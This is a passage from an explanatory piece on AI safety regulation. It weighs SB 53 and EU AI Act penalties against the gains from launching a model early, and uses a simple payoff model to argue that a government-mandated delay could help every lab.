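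When a law requires a lab to follow its published framework, a state can enforce what was a voluntary promise. But SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, which is small compared with the $60 million from launching Heron early. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover. For a lab with Anthropic's recent revenue, that could be about $2 billion a year, enough to change a launch decision.

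Such laws also give labs a reason to promise less. If a state can punish a company for breaking its own framework, the company's lawyers will prefer goals to commitments. Anthropic now keeps a separate compliance document for its legal duties, which leaves its main policy voluntary.

The best argument for law is the one Anthropic used to justify weakening its own promise. In the earlier case where complete hardening is worth only 7, a lab that waits 8 weeks alone gets a total of 11, less than the 12 from launching immediately, so no lab would choose to wait. Much of the loss from waiting comes from customers leaving for rivals. If a law made every lab wait, and this cut the loss from each week from 1 to 0.5, every lab would get a total of 15 with the same 8-week delay.

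Williams and Freund concluded that Anthropic should campaign harder for such rules. Its policy says that outside bodies should ideally judge every developer's safety case, and by October 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the industry to slow down, with Sam Altman's support. Competitors who privately agree to hold back products may violate competition law, which is another reason to involve a government. The government would still have to choose the right delay. If it made every lab wait six weeks for hardening that takes eight, they would all bear the cost of the delay without making anyone safer.
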